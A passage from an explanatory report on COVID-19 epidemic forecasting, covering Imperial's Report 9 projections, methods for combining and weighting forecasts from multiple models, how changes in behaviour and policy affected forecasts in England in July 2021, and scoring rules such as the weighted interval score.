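| Mitigation: home isolation of cases, household quarantine, and distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times surge capacity |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone, and closed schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | 1,200 to 4,900 beds |

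In the suppression runs, distancing and closures switched on when weekly critical-care cases passed a threshold and off when they fell to a quarter of it. Projected deaths were 8,700 with a threshold of 60 cases a week and 39,000 with a threshold of 400. With either threshold, distancing was in force for more than 70% of the two simulated years.

*Report 9* projected 510,000 deaths if the government imposed no controls and people didn't change their behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues called this scenario unlikely, because people would probably change their behaviour even without orders, so the UK's lower death toll doesn't show that the model failed. The projection also didn't depend much on the elaborate simulation. In the model, 81% of the population became infected, and 81% of about 65 million people, at a fatality rate of 0.9%, gives about 470,000 deaths. The report's 95% range for the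 fatality rate was 0.4% to 1.4%, which by the same multiplication gives 210,000 to 740,000 deaths, but the report gave no such range with its headline number.

Ferguson and colleagues found that the relative effectiveness of the measures hardly changed when they varied R from 2.0 to 2.6 or the fatality rate from 0.25% to 1%. Mitigation would have overwhelmed hospitals whether the unmitigated death toll was 300,000 or 600,000, so the choice between mitigation and suppression didn't depend on that figure.

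In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released files for reproducing the published tables. CODECHECK, a scheme for checking that research code can be rerun, certified that these files reproduce the published numbers. In 2021, computational scientists measured how much those numbers would change under other reasonable inputs. The code, CovidSim, had 940 inputs, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19. The scientists explored 60, narrowed these to 19, gave each a range in which every value was equally likely, and ran the code 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

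*Report 9* projected 8,700 deaths in the first scenario. The average across the new runs was almost double that, and some runs produced five or six times as many. The inputs varied by about 20% around their averages, while the projected deaths varied by 61%, so the code tripled the uncertainty. It doubled the uncertainty in the second scenario, which had a higher R and later restrictions. Three inputs accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation: the time between infection and becoming infectious, how far distancing reduced contacts in the community, and the delay before cases isolated.

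Even these wide ranges did not match the UK's actual deaths well. The simulated epidemics began too slowly, and the simulated restrictions differed from the government's. Varying the inputs could not correct for the wrong starting point or scenario.

### What one model's interval leaves out

An interval from a single model shows how much the outcome might vary if the model's structure is right. IHME's intervals allowed for a taller, later or wider bell curve, but not for any other shape. The 3,000 CovidSim runs varied 19 parameters within one fixed set of mechanisms. Extra data can make the problem worse, because it constrains a model's parameters more tightly and narrows the interval even when the interval is in the wrong place.

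Suppose model A predicts 100 hospital admissions and model B predicts 200, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10. Their 95% intervals are about 80 to 120 and 180 to 220. A forecaster who thinks the models are equally likely to be right adds the variance within each model, 10² or 100, to the variance between them, which is 50² or 2,500 because each central prediction is 50 away from their average. The total is 2,600, a standard deviation of about 51. Reporting only model A's interval leaves out about 96% of that variance.

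### Averaging quantiles or pooling probabilities

Quantile averaging combines models' forecasts by averaging their values at each probability level. Suppose two models have 95% intervals of 80.4 to 119.6 and 180.4 to 219.6. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives a combined 95% interval of about 130 to 170, which excludes both models' central predictions.

The linear opinion pool averages the probabilities that the models assign to each outcome. The lower limit of its 95% interval is its 2.5th percentile. Almost all of the probability below that limit comes from model A, which has half the weight, so the limit is approximately model A's 5th percentile, about 84. By symmetry, the upper limit is about 216.

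| Method | 95% interval | Probability of an outcome between 130 and 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 130 to 170 | About 95% |
| Linear opinion pool | 84 to 216 | About 0.1% |

Quantile averaging suits models that are noisy estimates of the same thing, because one team's overestimate offsets another's underestimate and the truth probably lies in between. The linear opinion pool suits rival theories of which one is roughly right. For example, model A might assume that immunity from past infection lasts and forecast 100, while model B assumes that it fades and forecasts 200. The outcome will then be near 100 or near 200, and a planner who prepares for 150 will be wrong either way. Publishing only the two ends of the pool's interval hides this split, so a chart should show both clusters.

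The size of the disagreement helps show which assumption is reasonable. If both models were well calibrated and their errors independent, the gap between their predictions would have a standard deviation of about 14. A gap of 100 is seven times that, which is practically impossible, so at least one model's interval must be wrong. Quantile averaging does not use this evidence and gives an interval as narrow as each model's own. If the models had predicted 100 and 110, the two methods would have given 85 to 125 and 83 to 127, and the choice between them would hardly matter.

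Pooling tends to make intervals too wide when the individual forecasts are already well calibrated. It is also vulnerable to extreme forecasts. If one of 20 equally weighted models predicts an absurdly high number, its forecast makes up 5% of the pool's probability, so the upper end of the pool's 95% interval falls at the median of that forecast.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined the quantiles of its teams' forecasts. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022), Ray, Brooks and colleagues, who ran the tests behind the hub's methods, acknowledge that this produced intervals of average width even when teams disagreed, and that pooling the forecast distributions would have needed a way to screen out extreme forecasts. The US Scenario Modeling Hub, whose teams looked months ahead and disagreed about mechanisms, adopted a trimmed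 version of the linear opinion pool. Both choices seem right for the questions the hubs were answering.

### Means, medians and trimming

From April 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined teams' forecasts into an ensemble by averaging their values at each quantile. Some teams occasionally submitted wild forecasts because of software errors, bad assumptions or odd data, and a single one could distort the mean. If five models predict 90, 100, 105, 110 and 5,000 deaths, the mean is 1,081 but the median is 105. The Hub reports that it switched to the median in the week of 28 July 2020. It also dropped the visual checks that staff had used to remove outlying forecasts.

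Later experience supported the switch to the median. When Ohio added a backlog of deaths to its data in mid-February 2021, the teams' forecasts for the state differed by orders of magnitude. Ray and colleagues found that the mean and median scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly in weeks like that one.

Trimming is a compromise between the two. Symmetric trimming drops an equal number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Exterior trimming drops the lowest lower limits and the highest upper limits, which helps if the models' intervals are too wide. Interior trimming drops the highest lower limits and the lowest upper limits, which helps if they are too narrow. The envelope method is the extreme case of interior trimming and keeps only the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative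 COVID-19 mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2022) compared these methods on about 18 months of the Hub's death forecasts. The table shows how much each improved on the mean, measured by the weighted interval score (WIS).

| Method | Weekly deaths | Cumulative deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7% better | 43% better |
| Symmetric trimming | 4% better | 40% better |
| Interior trimming | No difference | 17% better |
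| Exterior trimming | 2% worse | 11% better |
| Weighting by past score | 4% better | 23% better |
| Model with the best record so far | 20% worse | 18% better |
| Envelope | 252% worse | 318% worse |

The median's large advantage on cumulative deaths suggests that these forecasts had more extreme outliers. Choosing the model with the best record was worse than the median on both targets, so a forecaster who can't identify the right structure does better to combine models than to choose that model. For every method except the median, combining only compartmental models beat combining all the models. One limitation is that Taylor and Taylor used death counts as revised by January 2022.

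The median protects against outliers because extreme forecasts have little effect on it, even when they are correct. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and its forecast barely changed the median.

### Weighting by past performance

If some models are consistently better, they should count for more. Ray and colleagues tested a method that weights each model in proportion to e^(−θ × relative WIS), using its relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks. A relative WIS of 1 matches the Hub's simple baseline, and lower is better. If three models score 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, they get equal weight when θ is 0, and about 67%, 24% and 9% when θ is 5. Each week the method picks the θ that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks, using the data available at the time.

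Ray and colleagues developed the method on forecasts up to April 2021, fixed the settings, and then tested it on forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. For deaths, the weighted median of the ten best models beat the plain median in nearly every week, and the Hub adopted the weighted median for deaths in the week of 15 November 2021. For cases, weighting had helped during development but did worse than the plain median in the test.

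The most accurate model for forecasting cases kept changing. One strong model, LNQ-ens1, left the Hub in June 2021, and the weights moved towards Karlen-pypm, which forecast very well as the Delta wave began. A few weeks later, Karlen-pypm predicted continued growth as the wave faded and had the worst score of any model, while its weight was still rising. The same thing happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, which caught the start of the Omicron wave but overshot its peak. The weights that would have been best in hindsight often changed greatly from one week to the next.

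In January 2022 the Hub capped any model's weight at 30%. In a retrospective test, a cap of 20% to 30% greatly improved the weighted case forecasts, mostly near peaks, but hardly changed the death forecasts. In Europe, weighted forecasts were worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so for many countries the "top ten" had few usable forecasts.

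A forecaster should start with the unweighted median of the models' forecasts and add weights only after a weighted combination has been more accurate on new forecasts for the same target and region. Weighted forecasts of US deaths met that standard, probably because case counts changed earlier than deaths and so helped good models predict turning points.

### When the models are wrong together

Combining models cancels their errors only to the extent that the errors differ. Suppose ten models each have a typical error of 10. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten forecasts has a typical error of about 3.2. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, the average has a typical error of about 7.4, slightly worse than the 7.1 from averaging two independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not bring the error below 7.1.

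COVID-19 models were prone to err together because many teams fitted the same Johns Hopkins counts, used the same published estimates of the generation time, and extended the same recent trend. In July 2021, all but one of the Hub's case models missed the rapid growth caused by Delta, and no method of averaging the others could have produced a correct forecast. A linear opinion pool of 30 equally weighted models would have given the remaining model about 3% of the probability, just enough to raise the top of the 95% interval.

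The models in the Hub's ensemble also shared a weakness at peaks. When Gibson and colleagues adjusted the Hub's published forecasts of hospital admissions for the depletion of susceptible people, accuracy improved by about 5% overall and 10% before and during peaks. This single-parameter adjustment would hardly have helped if the individual models had already accounted for depletion properly.

Disagreement between models is better treated as a lower bound on structural uncertainty. Forecasters can make it more informative by including models that use different data and mechanisms, and by not counting near-duplicates separately. Ray and colleagues suggest grouping similar models and combining one summary from each group. If three nearly identical SEIR models predict 100 and a trend model predicts 200, the plain mean is 125 and the median is 100. Averaging one summary from each group gives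 150, while a linear opinion pool of the summaries puts equal weight on 100 and 200. Grouping also requires judgement, and a poor trend model shouldn't get half the weight just for being different.

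## Allowing for changes in policy and behaviour

Every epidemic model needs an assumption about how much contact people will have in the coming weeks. Contact changes when governments open or close businesses, and also when people become more or less careful on their own. In July 2021, cases in England went from rapid growth to steep decline within days, which SPI-M-O's modellers had not foreseen.

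### Four ways to treat the coming weeks

Suppose 1,000 people caught the virus this week and infections have been growing by about 30% a week. A forecaster who wants to predict weekly infections four weeks from now has four options.

| Treatment | Assumption | Infections in week four |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the trend | Growth stays at 30% a week, give or take 10 points | 2,900 (2,100 to 3,800) |
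| Assume a policy change | After two weeks, new restrictions make infections fall by 20% a week | 1,100 |
| Let transmission drift | Growth starts at about 30% and takes a random step every week | 2,900 (980 to 8,400) |
| Model the response to risk | Growth drops by 10 points for every 500 weekly infections above 1,000 | 2,100 |

Extrapolating the current trend works while policy and behaviour stay the same. The forecast range reflects only uncertainty about the current growth rate, so forecasts are too low when a wave takes off and too high after it peaks.

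A projection that assumes a policy change has a different central figure, but its range is no wider because it describes only one possible future. To turn it into a forecast, the forecaster has to estimate how likely the government is to act. If the chance is 40%, a linear opinion pool puts 40% of the probability near 1,100 (the projection with the change) and 60% near 2,900 (the projection without it), with little in between.

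Random drift widens the forecast in both directions. In the example, the logarithm of the weekly growth factor takes a step each week with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first step affects all four weeks of growth, the second affects three, and so on, so the logarithm of the week-four figure has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(4² + 3² + 2² + 1²), or about 0.55. The 95% interval is 1,070 to 1,580 after one week and 980 to 8,400 after four. The method requires no theory of why people change their habits, but it doesn't predict which way they will change.

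When the model includes people's response to risk, infections in the example level off at 2,500 a week, even though many people can still be infected. If people react to figures that are two weeks out of date, infections climb to about 3,400, drop below 1,900 and keep swinging by smaller amounts. Modelling the response is the only one of the four treatments that produces plateaus and repeated small waves by itself. But the forecaster has to know how strongly people respond, and that changes as they tire of precautions or get vaccinated.

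### What modellers assumed

The US Forecast Hub asked its teams for "unconditional" forecasts, which account for every possible change in the epidemic's course, but few teams supplied them. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that only seven of 28 models of deaths explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that only three of 26 case models did so: COVIDAnalytics-DELPHI, CU-select and UCLA-SuEIR. Assuming that behaviour will change helps only if the assumed change is roughly right, and of these three, only CU-select was among the six teams that beat the Hub's simple baseline for both state and national forecasts.

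Most of the other models made forecasts that held only if current conditions continued, even though the Hub had asked for unconditional ones. A user who read their intervals as unconditional would have been overconfident. For forecasts a few weeks ahead, a team can fix this easily by measuring how much the growth rate has changed from week to week in the past and adding random steps of that size to the projected rate.

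Transmission models that left out people's reactions tended to forecast too much spread. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that Imperial's model and many others substantially overestimated transmission, even in the first four weeks of a forecast. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy* that erratic government policy also made model forecasts worse.

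When a policy change was coming, SPI-M-O added scenarios to its weekly projections of current trends. Its *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), dated 7 July, showed the current trend alongside four scenarios in which R jumped on 19 July to 1.1, 1.5, 1.8 or 2.1. Three academic groups separately modelled the reopening over a longer period, and their central scenarios assumed that people would not change their behaviour as infections rose.

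### England, July 2021

England was due to remove its last legal limits on social contact on 19 July 2021, four weeks late because of the Delta variant. SPI-M-O put R at 1.2 to 1.5 and wrote that nobody could predict how behaviour would change. The University of Warwick's *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity Step 4.2* (2021) modelled seven patterns of behaviour. The projected peak ranged from 668 hospital admissions a day if people relaxed their precautions slowly to 2,490 if they relaxed them abruptly.

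Public statements were more definite. ITV News' *Covid wave 'may not peak until September'* (2021) quoted Neil Ferguson of Imperial College, who told the BBC on 18 July that it was hard to be certain but that 100,000 cases a day was "almost inevitable". He thought 1,000 admissions a day almost certain, and double those figures possible but much harder to predict. In the same interview, according to BBC News' *Covid: UK faces a difficult summer*, he said the best projections put the peak between August and mid-September.

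Cases had already peaked. The Conversation's *Why COVID cases are now falling in the UK* gives 54,674 new UK cases on 17 July and 23,511 on 27 July, a halving about every eight days. *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England's roadmap out of lockdown* (Eales, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used an average generation time of 4.58 days for Delta. With that generation time, this rate of decline implies an R of roughly 0.7. Comparing two single days, one of them the peak, probably exaggerates the drop. Still, for R to fall to 0.7 from SPI-M-O's range of 1.2 to 1.5, transmission had to fall by something like 40% to 55%.

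BBC News' *Covid cases and hospital admissions down* reported in early August that admissions seemed to have stayed below 1,000 a day, in line with the modellers' written scenarios of a gradual return to normal. The mistake was to call one part of the scenarios' range almost certain when the modellers had said they couldn't predict the behaviour that would determine the outcome.

### Why cases fell

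SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (28 July 2021) gives two reasons why immunity could not fully explain the downturn, although some scientists thought the country had reached an equilibrium between infection and immunity. Growing immunity would have slowed the epidemic gradually, and areas would have peaked at different times because vaccine uptake and past infection varied from place to place. Instead, cases turned down suddenly and almost uniformly, and case rates had never been so similar across local authorities. The pace of vaccination supports SPI-M-O's argument. The country gave about 4 million doses in the fortnight to 5 July, so another week at that rate would have reached less than 4% of a population of about 56 million. Immunity did matter, because it had brought R close enough to 1 for changes in behaviour to push it below.

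Less testing could not explain the fall either, because the share of tests that were positive also dropped. That left SPI-M-O with four explanations: school holidays, the Euro 2020 football championship, warm weather, and the large number of people isolating after contact with a case.

The timing of school holidays fits the fall in cases better in Scotland than in England. Scottish schools broke up in late June, and Scottish cases peaked on 30 June and then fell fast. In England the holidays began at about the same time as the reopening, which was too late to cause the mid-July peak, although they could have kept cases falling afterwards.

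The Euro 2020 football championship ran from 11 June to 11 July 2021, and England reached the final. Millions of people gathered to watch and then stopped gathering, which would produce a peak in reported cases about a week after the final. In *Impact of the Euro 2020 championship on the spread of COVID-19*, Dehning, Mohr and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect by looking for a surplus of male cases soon after matches, since more men than women gathered to watch and match dates did not depend on the state of the epidemic. They attributed about 840,000 cases across 12 countries to the championship, with a 95% range of 390,000 to 1.26 million. The effects were strongest in England and Scotland, and the match between the two raised Scotland's R by about 3.5 for a single day.

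Contact tracing understates the championship's effect because it counts the people who attended events and not those they later infected. *Contributions of the EURO 2020 football championship events to a third wave* reports that 2,632 infected people in Scotland said they had attended championship events, only about 4% of all cases there from 11 June to 7 July. Dehning and colleagues estimated about four later cases for each one caught at a match gathering, which would bring the Scottish share to around 20%. Their own estimate of the share for the weeks after the England match was about 30%.

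The NHS app sent alerts telling people to isolate if they had been near a case. In July it sent so many that newspapers called the surge the "pingdemic". Alerts rise with both infections and mixing, so they act as an automatic response to risk that is strongest when the epidemic is growing fastest.

In data from REACT-1, a survey that swabbed random samples of people in England, Eales and colleagues found that London's R fell from 1.56 on 16 June to 0.88 on 12 July. Each figure averages the previous two weeks, so transmission in London was falling before the Euro 2020 final. The uncertainty range for the later figure, 0.63 to 1.21, is too wide to show that London's epidemic was already shrinking.

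Karl Friston of University College London told the Science Media Centre that the fall in cases was "unremarkable" under his type of model, in which contact rates change over time. His model had estimated a surge in contacts that peaked around 28 June. He said this after cases had begun to fall, so it doesn't show that the model would have predicted the fall. He also expected no further surge until winter, but Delta cases rose again in October.

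### The Warwick series

The Warwick group later inferred behaviour from epidemic data. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022) measure what they call precautionary behaviour on a scale from pre-pandemic mixing to strict lockdown. They estimate it by finding the level at which their model reproduces the admissions, deaths, bed occupancy and share of positive tests in each region. It covers everything other than immunity that reduces transmission, including masks, home testing and isolation.

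People quickly became more cautious whenever the government imposed restrictions, and slowly became less cautious at other times. But in June 2021 they grew more cautious as they worried about Delta, although the government had just loosened restrictions. Their caution fell sharply during the championship and rose again with the app alerts. The law set a minimum level of caution, and how far people went beyond it depended on how much risk they saw.

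Up to and including June 2021, Warwick's projections assumed that behaviour would change in a single step on the day the rules changed. In the June version, Delta's R, before allowing for immunity, rose from 3.85 to 5.66 on reopening. In July the group switched to gradual change, but none of its seven patterns included the football surge or the alerts. Keeling and colleagues think that modellers might have anticipated these events but not their size.

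The series can't show which explanation of the July turn was right. The caution figure includes the effects of anything the model leaves out, such as warm weather, and the group attached the labels by matching dates. The figure is also hard to estimate in real time, and the group's first estimates for August and September 2021 turned out too low.

Keeling and colleagues argue that a true forecast, covering all the uncertainty about behaviour and new variants, would probably have intervals too wide to be useful. That is a good reason to publish scenarios for an outlook of several months, but it doesn't justify leaving behaviour out of a two-week forecast, where a moderate allowance for changing behaviour makes the forecast only slightly less useful.

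### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People can react to a published forecast. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made accurate economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that will still be correct after people react to it.

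Suppose infections would reach 100,000 a day if no forecast were published, and that for every 10,000 daily infections forecast, people become careful enough to prevent 6,000. A forecast of 100,000 would then lead to 40,000 infections a day. A forecast of 62,500 would prevent 37,500 and turn out to be correct.

Sometimes no single forecast can be correct once the government responds to it. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), the government imposes distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above 50% is then followed by no outbreak, and any lower forecast is followed by a large outbreak. Publishing two conditional forecasts, many cases without distancing and few with it, solves this problem. Both are correct whatever the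 government decides, which supports giving ministers one projection for each option. This works only if the forecasts affect the outcome solely through the government's decision. If the projection without distancing frightens people into staying at home, it will be too high even when the government does nothing.

Scoring becomes difficult for the same reason. The forecast of 100,000 gets a bad score and the forecast of 62,500 a perfect one, though the first led to 22,500 fewer infections each day. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always achieve calibration when their forecasts shape outcomes, but warns that such forecasts are not always desirable. In the distancing example, a forecaster who alternates between 50% and 51% will see an outbreak about half the time, so the forecasts will be almost perfectly calibrated but give the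 government no information. The problem is smallest for forecasts of deaths two weeks ahead, because past infections largely determine those deaths.

Evidence that this happened during COVID-19 is suggestive but inconclusive. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* points out that the US and UK took major national action only after Imperial published its projections in March 2020, and that the epidemics then diverged from those projections. But signs of the epidemic were widespread by then, so the projections were not the only possible cause.

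BBC News reported that officials publicised the high case figures in July 2021 partly to influence behaviour. "We knew we had to rein things back again," a government source said. Ferguson's interview came after the peak and can't have caused it. Earlier warnings might have contributed, though SPI-M-O did not list them among its explanations. The evidence that people reacted to warnings in general is stronger for December 2021. Keeling and colleagues found that people became markedly more cautious over Christmas as Omicron spread, and in their account no new laws explained the change. But people were reacting to news of the variant as well as to any forecast.

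### Did behavioural data improve forecasts?

Google and other companies published data on how much people were moving around. Nine of the 28 US death models and seven of the 26 case models included mobility data. Of the seven individual death models with the best scores, four used data beyond counts of cases, admissions and deaths. That doesn't show that the extra data helped, because the models differed in many other ways. Cramer and colleagues cite research that found small but measurable gains from additional real-time data.

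Mobility is an imperfect measure of risky contact, because an evening in a crowded living room may involve less travel than a day at the office but more risky contact. Warwick's caution series matched Google's figures for workplaces and transit stations closely in London, but less closely in North West England. Dehning and colleagues found no relationship between changes in mobility and the number of cases that the championship caused in each country.

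Surveys that ask people about their contacts are closer to what a model needs. In early July 2021 the CoMix survey showed that adults' contacts had barely changed since the spring and were still far below normal. Modellers had been unable to tell how much of the recent growth came from looser rules in May and how much from Delta. The survey helped them conclude that mixing had changed little, which was partly why they lowered their projections. They still could not tell from it what people would do after 19 July.

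Recent work tries to model how people react to an epidemic. *Mechanics of pandemics*, a 2026 review, treats the virus, the public and policymakers as one system in which each responds to the others. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) describes a forecasting model in which rising cases increase perceived risk, which reduces contact and so lowers later cases. It argues that the relationships purely data-driven models learn before a policy change stop holding afterwards, when forecasts matter most.

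Such models need to separate changes in behaviour by their causes. *Disentangling enforced and voluntary behaviour change during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Bussemakers, Giardina and de Bruin, 2026) used Dutch surveys and mobility data on seven protective behaviours to distinguish people's own reactions to the epidemic, adherence to official advice and compliance with the law. A forecaster can look up next week's law, but predicting people's own reactions to the epidemic requires predicting the epidemic itself.

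The Forecast Hub's records can't show whether allowing for changes in policy and behaviour improves accuracy, because the Hub did not collect versions of the same model with and without a given feature. A fair test would be to run one model both ways, using the data available at each date, and report the scores around turning points such as July 2021 separately from those for quiet weeks.

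## Measuring calibration and accuracy

To find out whether changing a model improved its forecasts, a forecaster has to score both versions against what happened. A good forecast is calibrated and also sharp, meaning that its intervals are narrow enough to be useful. A scenario projection is harder to score, because its assumptions may not have come true.

### Coverage and calibration plots

Suppose a team published one forecast a week for 20 weeks. Its coverage at each level is the share of those weeks in which the observation fell inside the interval. The last column gives the chance that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have had coverage this low or lower, if the weeks were independent.

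| Stated level | Weeks inside | Coverage | Chance by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 40% | 25% |
| 80% | 13 | 65% | 9% |
| 95% | 16 | 80% | 2% |

A calibration plot puts the stated level on the horizontal axis and the coverage on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points above it mean the intervals were too wide, and points below it, like this team's, mean they were too narrow. The shortfall at 50% could easily be luck, but the one at 95% probably isn't.

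Coverage doesn't show whether the observations outside an interval fall above or below it. If 95% of observations fall inside a team's 95% intervals but all the rest fall above them, the interval plot looks perfect at that level. A quantile plot shows the problem because it gives the share of observations below each limit. That share should be 2.5% for the lower limit and 97.5% for the upper one, but here it is 0% and 95%.

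Another common chart, the probability integral transform (PIT) histogram, shows where in each forecast distribution the observation landed, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The histogram is roughly flat if the forecasts are calibrated, U-shaped if the intervals are too narrow, humped in the middle if they are too wide, and taller on the right if the forecasts are usually too low.

Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster who publishes "0 to 10 million deaths" in 19 weeks and "0 to 1" in the twentieth will have 95% coverage, but the forecasts will be useless. Honest forecasters can also get misleadingly good coverage by accident. If a team's 95% intervals contain every outcome in 90 quiet weeks and only half the outcomes in 10 turbulent ones, overall coverage is exactly 95%.

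Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, a guide to widely used scoring software, treat a good calibration plot as necessary but not sufficient. They repeat the standard rule that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. In the US Forecast Hub's death forecasts, the simple baseline and the ensemble had almost the same coverage, but Cramer and colleagues found the ensemble 39% more accurate by the weighted interval score.

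### The interval score and the WIS

The interval score combines sharpness and calibration in one number, and lower is better. For a single interval it is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y misses the interval)

Here l and u are the interval's lower and upper limits, y is the observation, and α is the probability the forecaster assigned to values outside the interval, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval and 0.5 for a 50% interval. The first term is the interval's width, and the second is zero if the observation falls inside the interval.

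The multiplier 2/α makes honest reporting the best strategy. For a 95% interval it is 40, so raising the upper limit by one death always adds 1 to the score but removes 40 whenever the observation lies above the limit. Raising the limit therefore improves the expected score until the chance of exceeding it falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is where the upper limit of a 95% interval belongs. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe.

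The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the version that the Hub used:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS₁ + … + (α_K/2) × IS_K] ÷ (K + ½)

Here m is the median, K is the number of intervals, and IS₁ to IS_K are their interval scores. The Hub used 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. With no intervals, the WIS is the distance between the median and the observation, so it has the same units as the data.

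Suppose forecast A has a median of 100, a 50% interval of 80–130 and a 95% interval of 50–200. Forecast B has the same median but is less certain, with intervals of 70–150 and 30–300. If 240 deaths occur, A's score takes four steps:

- The median is 140 too low, and half of that is 70.
- The 50% interval has a width of 50 and a penalty of 4 × 110 = 440. The total of 490, times 0.25, is 122.5.
- The 95% interval has a width of 150 and a penalty of 40 × 40 = 1,600. The total of 1,750, times 0.025, is 43.75.
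- The sum is 236.25, and dividing by 2.5 gives 94.5.

The weighted interval score (WIS) is the sum of penalties for wide prediction intervals, overprediction and underprediction. An error in the median counts as overprediction or underprediction.

| Observed | Forecast | Width | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | A | 6.5 | 0 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 110 | B | 10.7 | 0 | 2 | 12.7 |
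| 240 | A | 6.5 | 0 | 88 | 94.5 |
| 240 | B | 10.7 | 0 | 64 | 74.7 |

B's extra width makes its score 4.2 points worse in an ordinary week and 19.8 points better in a surge. If every week is one or the other, B is better on average once surges make up more than 17.5% of weeks (4.2 ÷ 24). A single week can't show which forecaster is better, since B scores worse in most weeks but may still be the one to rely on.

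### The log score

Before COVID-19, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge used the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. It penalises overconfidence much more than the weighted interval score (WIS) does, and it falls to negative infinity if the forecast gave the outcome zero probability. The organisers set a floor of −10, which made the score improper.

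The log score also needs a full probability distribution, but the Hub collected only 23 quantiles, so an evaluator would have to guess the distribution's shape outside the 98% interval. Bracher and colleagues point out that with more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model would have about one observation outside that interval every week.

The log score and the WIS can rank the same forecasts differently. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast of hospital beds has a mean of 60 and a 95th percentile of 118, and another has a mean of 80 and a 95th percentile of 128. If 190 patients arrive, the first has the better log score because its longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second has the better WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because it was closer to 190. A manager who had prepared for the 95th percentile would have had ten more beds with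 the second forecast, which supports the WIS. But Bosse and colleagues suggest using the log score for bed capacity because they consider caution preferable to overconfidence there. Neither score accounts for the consequences of a bed shortage.

### Relative WIS and missing forecasts

A mean WIS of 30 could be excellent for Texas in January 2021 and poor for Vermont that June, so evaluators compare each model with a baseline. The Hub's baseline repeated the latest weekly count and set the width of its intervals from past week-to-week changes.

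Models also missed weeks, and a model that skipped the difficult ones would have a flattering average. Suppose there are eight quiet weeks and two surge weeks:

| | WIS in quiet weeks | WIS in surge weeks | Mean WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 28 |
| Model X | 8 | 80 | 22.4 |
| Model Y | 9 | No forecasts | 9 |

Y has the best mean, although X beat it in every week they shared. The Hub's method compares models in pairs, using only forecasts that both made. X's ratio to the baseline is 22.4 ÷ 28 = 0.8, and its ratio to Y is 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89. The method then takes the geometric mean of each model's ratios, including a 1 for itself, which for three ratios is the cube root of their product. This gives 0.89 for X, 1.00 for Y and 1.12 for the baseline. Dividing by the baseline's figure gives a relative WIS of 0.8 for X and 0.9 for Y, which puts X ahead.

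The adjustment can't show how Y would have done in a surge. It works well if a model's advantage is about the same in easy and hard weeks, but that assumption fails if a team stops submitting when its model struggles. Cramer and colleagues required forecasts for at least 60% of weeks, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Relative WIS also depends on the quality of the baseline. A flat baseline is easy to beat during steady growth and hard to beat on a plateau. It also repeats reporting backlogs, so any team that ignores them gains an advantage unrelated to forecasting the epidemic.

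### Raw counts or logarithms

When WIS is computed on raw counts, large states and peak weeks dominate the average. Bracher and colleagues defend this, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse error than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. A percentage error would treat the two as equal.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* for scoring the logarithms of forecasts and observations as well as the raw counts. Epidemics grow by multiplication, so an error on the log scale measures how wrong the forecast growth rate was. Suppose cases double from 1,000 to 2,000 in two weeks. One team expected no growth and forecast 1,000, while another expected twice the growth rate and forecast 4,000. Both teams misjudged the growth rate by the same amount, so their errors are equal on the log scale, but on raw counts the second team's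 error is twice as large.

Scoring the logarithms instead of the raw counts can reverse a ranking. For forecasts A and B, it raises the break-even share of surge weeks from 17.5% to about 28%, because B's lower limit of 30 makes its interval very wide in relative terms and A's miss at 240 counts for less. If surges make up a fifth of weeks, B scores better on raw counts and A scores better on logarithms.

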